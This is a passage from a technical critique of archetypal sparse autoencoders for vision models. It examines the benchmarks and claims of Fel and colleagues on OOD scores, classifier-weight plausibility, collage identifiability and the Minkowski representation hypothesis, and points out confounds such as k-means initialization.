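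The table shows three atoms, each an equal mixture of (1, 0) and a second activation. Proposition E.4 would give a bound of 0.5 for all of them:

| Second activation | Cosine between the two activations | Length of the atom | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.894 | 0.106 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.707 | 0.293 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 0.447 | 0.553 |

The last atom scores above 0.5 because the two activations partly cancel. Such mixtures are easy to form on centred data, so an atom can lie in the hull and still score badly. Starting from k-means centroids helps more. If the activations in a cluster have length one and an average pairwise cosine of 0.6, their centroid has a length of about 0.77 and an OOD score of at most 0.23 before training begins. Fel and colleagues do not report the score of the untrained dictionary, which would show how much of the 0.060 comes from k-means.

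A low score may not be desirable either. SAEs rest on the idea that an activation combines several concepts. If so, the atom for a single concept should differ from every whole activation. If each activation were the sum of five equally strong, perpendicular concepts, each atom in an exactly correct dictionary would have a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.447, with its closest activations. The dictionary's OOD score would be 0.553, almost the same as the TopK SAE's. A dictionary of 2,000 randomly chosen activations would get a perfect score of 0 without separating any concepts.

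### Atoms that cancel each other

Another measure, negative interference, rises when two atoms often fire together but have a negative dot product, and so partly cancel each other. Fel and colleagues report 135.7 for the TopK SAE and 0.012 for the RA-SAE. A low value makes codes easier to read, because a large weight on an atom then means its direction is present in the reconstruction.

Part of this difference may come from where the data lie relative to the origin. If most centroids have positive dot products with one another, as is likely without centring, atoms built from them will rarely point in opposing directions. But a low value does not require the hull constraint, since semi-NMF, whose atoms are unconstrained, scored 0.005.

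Fel and colleagues also report higher connectivity for the RA-SAE (0.159, against 0.002 for the TopK SAE) and read it as a sign that its concepts combine in more ways. But their formula is one minus the share of atom pairs that fire together, so a higher value means that fewer pairs combine. The TopK SAE's low value is expected, because about 200 of its 2,000 atoms are active at a time and almost every pair will fire together somewhere in 250 million activations.

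### Alignment with classifier weights

An image classifier's last layer has one weight vector for each class, and the class score is the dot product of that vector with the activation, plus a constant. These vectors are directions that the network is known to use. The plausibility benchmark checks whether a dictionary contains them. For each class vector vᵢ, Fel and colleagues find the best-aligned atom and then average over the c classes:

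Plausibility = (1/c) Σᵢ maxⱼ ⟨vᵢ, dⱼ⟩.

A score of 1 means that every class vector has an atom in exactly its direction. The benchmark covers ConvNeXt, ResNet and ViT. DINOv2, the main model in the other experiments, is not among them. The table gives some of the results:

| Model | Dictionary | 512 atoms | 4,000 atoms | 32,000 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | TopK SAE | 0.168 | 0.167 | 0.168 |
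| ConvNeXt | A-SAE | 0.217 | 0.389 | 0.400 |
| ConvNeXt | RA-SAE, δ = 1 | 0.117 | 0.312 | 0.558 |
| ResNet | TopK SAE | 0.230 | 0.320 | 0.313 |
| ResNet | A-SAE | 0.592 | 0.601 | 0.613 |
| ResNet | RA-SAE, δ = 1 | 0.615 | 0.619 | 0.621 |
| ViT | TopK SAE | 0.132 | 0.227 | 0.294 |
| ViT | A-SAE | 0.208 | 0.310 | 0.372 |
| ViT | RA-SAE, δ = 1 | 0.150 | 0.362 | 0.501 |

Across all the sizes and values of δ tested, the archetypal dictionary beat the TopK SAE in 80 of 84 comparisons. The four exceptions were ConvNeXt dictionaries with about 500 or 1,000 atoms and a δ of 0.1 or 1. With 512 atoms and δ = 1, the RA-SAE scored 0.117 and the TopK SAE scored 0.168. With 32,000 atoms, the RA-SAE scored more than three times as high as the TopK SAE.

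Larger dictionaries have an advantage in any measure that picks the best atom. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, correct for this in their matching score by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Chance explains very little of the RA-SAE's rise in plausibility from 0.117 to 0.558. Random atoms with 2,048 coordinates, the width of ConvNeXt activations, would score about 0.07 with 512 atoms and 0.09 with 32,000.

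The centroids are a more likely explanation. In a well-trained classifier, the weight vector for a class tends to point from the overall mean towards that class's average activation, a pattern known as neural collapse. K-means groups similar activations, so some centroids should lie near class averages. An archetypal SAE would then start with atoms already aligned with the classifier, while a TopK SAE with random atoms would have to learn those directions. The effect should grow with dictionary size, because the published initialization places 512 atoms on only 512 of the centroids but can place 32,000 atoms on all of them.

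However, the starting point cannot explain every difference in the table. The strict A-SAE and the RA-SAE can start from the same 32,000 centroids, yet on ConvNeXt they ended at 0.400 and 0.558, which correspond to angles of about 66° and 56°. Training must have moved some atoms in the RA-SAE closer to the class vectors, or moved atoms in the A-SAE away from them. An offset of length 1 can turn an atom by 10° only if the atom is shorter than about 6, whereas a typical standardized ConvNeXt activation has a length of about 45. So either the atoms were short, which would make the relaxed decoder almost unconstrained, or the two versions also learned different weights on the centroids.

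If the relaxed decoder was almost unconstrained, its high plausibility score probably came from the starting centroids rather than the hull constraint. Training an unconstrained decoder from the same centroids would test this directly. Measuring plausibility before training would also help, and requires only the centroids and the classifier's weights.

Another weakness of the plausibility score is that it can change when the same vector is added to every class's weights, even though this shifts all the class scores equally and leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged. Suppose two classes have the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). An atom along (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with each. If we add (3, 3) to both, they become (4, 3) and (3, 4), and the cosines rise to 0.99, although the atom still doesn't help distinguish the classes. On ResNet, 512 confined atoms scored almost as high as 32,000,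 which could mean that a few atoms matched a component shared by many classes. Subtracting the average class vector from each class's weights before scoring would remove that component.

### Separating objects in collages

For their second benchmark, Fel and colleagues made images whose contents they knew. They used the image generator Midjourney to create twelve sets of objects, such as gems, flowers and watches, with between 9 and 20 objects in each set. For each set, they assembled 2,000 training collages and 2,000 test collages, each containing four different objects. A vision model turned each collage into one pooled activation, and each dictionary had exactly as many atoms as there were objects.

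They call this a test of "soft identifiability". If a dictionary has separated the objects, each object should have an atom that fires when the object is present and stays silent when it is absent. For object j, the accuracy is

Accuracyⱼ = max over i and λ of P((zᵢ > λ) = yⱼ),

where zᵢ is the code of atom i, λ is a threshold and yⱼ is 1 if the object is in the image and 0 if not. In words, they choose the atom and threshold that best predict whether the object is there, and record how often the prediction is right. The table gives averages over the twelve sets:

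| Method | DINOv2 | ResNet | SigLIP | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex NMF | 0.765 | 0.758 | 0.764 | 0.763 |
| k-means | 0.768 | 0.762 | 0.768 | 0.770 |
| TopK SAE | 0.814 | 0.815 | 0.829 | 0.833 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.830 | 0.833 | 0.836 | 0.842 |
| RA-SAE | 0.945 | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| A-SAE | 0.948 | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.962 |

If each image contains four of n objects, a predictor that always answers "absent" is right in a fraction 1 − 4/n of cases, which is 0.56 for 9 objects and 0.80 for 20. Every method can do at least this well by setting the threshold so high that no atom fires. The always-absent average over the twelve sets should therefore be no higher than about 0.76, the lowest average in the table, and convex NMF and k-means may have learned almost nothing useful.

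The baseline makes the archetypal result look better. If always answering "absent" scores 0.76 on DINOv2, the TopK SAE removes about 22% of the remaining errors and the A-SAE about 78%. The A-SAE also beat the TopK SAE in all 48 comparisons (twelve sets with each of four models), by at least 0.049 each time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

How could confined atoms represent single objects when every image contains four? Suppose that a pooled activation is simply the average of four object vectors, and that there are twelve objects. Any weighted average of activations is then at most one quarter ruby, so no atom in the hull can be pure ruby. But if we average all the images that contain a ruby and subtract the overall mean, the result is

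(1/4 − 1/12) × (ruby − average of the other eleven objects).

After centring, the hull therefore contains a direction that distinguishes rubies from everything else, and an atom can reach it by averaging the activations of images that all contain a ruby. Real networks don't combine objects this simply, but the calculation shows why weighted averages of activations might suit the task.

The benchmark result does not show that the hull constraint caused the gain. Convex NMF confines its atoms to the same hull and had the lowest score on every model, so the constraint is not enough on its own. The benchmark also scores the codes, which come from the unconstrained encoder. A decoder that starts from real data may help the encoder learn useful codes early in training, and an unconstrained decoder with the same starting point might gain just as much. Fel and colleagues do not give K or the number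 of centroids for these dictionaries. If K was well below four, for example, a TopK SAE could not mark all four objects at once.

The task is also very different from the usual use of SAEs, where researchers rarely know the number of concepts and most dictionaries have thousands of atoms. Klotz and colleagues note that the collages lack visual richness, which may limit their value for testing larger SAEs. They propose a more realistic test that uses pairs of synthetic images differing in a single attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly. They match atoms to attributes using human annotations, then check whether the matched atoms switch on or off when the attribute changes. On CLIP and DINOv2, larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but could respond less reliably to these changes. Running the same test on archetypal and free SAEs would show whether the advantage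 on collages extends to more natural images.

### Concepts in large dictionaries

Fel and colleagues also describe individual concepts from an RA-SAE with 16,000 atoms on DINOv2. One atom fired on the shadows of dogs, another on barbers but not their customers, and a third along the edges of petals. For images of rabbits, the five most important atoms included separate ones for ears, face, body and paws, which the researchers judged more finely divided than the TopK SAE's. These selected examples show that some atoms are easy to interpret. In a fairer comparison, people would rate random atoms from both kinds of SAE without knowing which was which.

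*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel and colleagues, October 2025) studies DINOv2 with a dictionary of 32,000 atoms, the largest archetypal dictionary covered here. The atoms were built from 128,000 centroids of activations from 1.4 million images. The SAE used an average of eight atoms per token and explained more than 88% of the variance. The paper's formula for the dictionary has no offset, so this appears to be a strict A-SAE. If so, a strict A-SAE can reconstruct DINOv2's activations well when it has enough atoms and centroids.

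Fel and colleagues measured how much each atom contributes to a task by multiplying its average code by its alignment with the weights of a linear classifier. The most important atoms for several animal classes included what they call "Elsewhere" concepts. An Elsewhere atom for rabbits fires on the tokens around a rabbit but not on the rabbit itself. It also stops firing if the rabbit is removed, so it is not a background detector. The researchers established this by hiding random parts of an image thousands of times and recording the atom's response, which depended most on whether the rabbit was visible.

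This finding matters for anyone who labels atoms from heat maps, which show only where an atom fires. Someone looking at a heat map of the Elsewhere atom could conclude that the network recognizes rabbits by their surroundings. Fel and colleagues interpret the atom as a kind of logical statement that the object is in the image but not at this token. A simpler possibility is that the network copies information about the object to the other tokens, where the atom detects it.

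Other tasks relied on different atoms. The fifty atoms most important for segmentation, which divides an image into regions, all followed the outlines of objects. The atoms most important for estimating depth fell mostly into three families, which responded to perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture. Hundreds of atoms fired only on DINOv2's register tokens, which are extra tokens that do not correspond to any part of the image. Some of these atoms responded to lighting or motion blur.

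This dictionary also contains the nearly opposite atoms mentioned earlier, including a pair for white shirts and black shirts. Centring alone can create such pairs. If half the shirts in a data set are white and half are black, their mean is halfway between, and the two kinds deviate from it in exactly opposite directions.

These results are good evidence that a large archetypal SAE is useful for studying a vision model. They don't show that the constraint makes it useful, since the study didn't compare it with a free SAE of the same size.

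Fel and colleagues also do not establish their claim that the dictionary became more coherent during training, meaning that more of its atoms came to point in similar directions. They state that the dictionary was initialized at random, and they compare the trained atoms with random vectors spread evenly in all directions. But random weights on the centroids would not normally produce atoms spread in this way, and neither would the initialization in the published code, since the centroids may already be similar to one another. Comparing the trained dictionary with the actual initial one is the only way to tell how much of the coherence arose in training.

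### The Minkowski hypothesis

Ordinary SAEs treat an activation as a sum of a few nearly perpendicular directions, each with any strength. Fel and colleagues instead propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis, partly to explain the clusters and opposite pairs in their dictionary. Under this hypothesis, archetypes fall into groups, such as animals, colours and textures, and an activation is the sum of weighted averages, one from each of a few groups. A token might be close to "rabbit" among the animals, "brown" among the colours and "fluffy" among the textures.

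For example, suppose one group contains (1, 0) and (3, 0) and another contains (0, 1) and (0, 2). Weighted averages within the first group cover the segment from (1, 0) to (3, 0), and those within the second cover the segment from (0, 1) to (0, 2). Adding each point on the first segment to each point on the second gives a filled rectangle with corners (1, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 2), called the Minkowski sum of the two segments.

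The main theoretical argument comes from attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between tokens:

1. An attention head calculates a vector, called a value, for each token. Its output is a weighted average of these values, so it lies in their convex hull.
2. A linear map then transforms the output. This moves the corners of the hull but leaves the weights unchanged.
3. The layer adds the outputs of all its heads, so the total lies in the Minkowski sum of their hulls.

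This is a good reason to expect some convex structure in a transformer. But the values depend on the image, so each image has its own hulls, and the argument doesn't show that all images share one set of archetypes. A transformer layer also adds its input and the output of a feedforward network, neither of which has to be an average of a fixed set of points.

The hypothesis also doesn't directly justify confining atoms to the data's hull. In the example, the archetype (3, 0) is outside the rectangle, and no non-negative combination of points in the rectangle has its direction, so an archetypal SAE trained on these points could not use it as an atom. Subtracting the centre of the rectangle, (2, 1.5), solves this. One group becomes (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the other becomes (0, −0.5) and (0, 0.5), and all four points lie in the centred rectangle. The codes still differ, because the hypothesis requires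 the weights within each active group to sum to one and an SAE does not.

Fel and colleagues offer three observations from DINOv2's last layer as preliminary evidence. In the first, a straight line from one token's activation to another's soon left the region containing real activations, while a path through neighbouring activations stayed close to the data. They consider this consistent with the hypothesis, but a Minkowski sum of convex sets is convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The result fits only a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which different inputs use different groups or real activations fill only part of the sum.

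Next, they ran classical archetypal analysis on the tokens of individual images. About ten archetypes per image were enough to match an SAE's reconstruction error. The comparison favours archetypal analysis, which can choose new archetypes for every image while the SAE uses one dictionary for all of them. The result also isn't evidence for convex structure in particular, because ten archetypes span at most nine dimensions around their mean, so PCA with nine components would fit each image at least as well. It mainly shows that the tokens of one image vary in only a few dimensions.

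The third observation is that archetypes fall into groups that tend to be active together. These groups appear as blocks when the table of joint activity is sorted by cluster. The hypothesis predicts such blocks, but sorting any table by cluster tends to produce some, so a comparison with shuffled data would make the evidence more convincing. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that other geometries could produce all three patterns and that their evidence comes from one model.

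If the hypothesis is right, researchers who steer a network by altering its activations would do better to move an activation towards an archetype and stop there, because pushing it ever further along a direction would eventually take it out of the region of valid activations. The hypothesis would also limit what any SAE can recover. Fel and colleagues prove that different collections of convex sets can have the same Minkowski sum, so a layer's activations alone generally do not determine the groups. They suggest finding the groups using attention weights and earlier layers, which an archetypal SAE trained on a single layer does not have access to.
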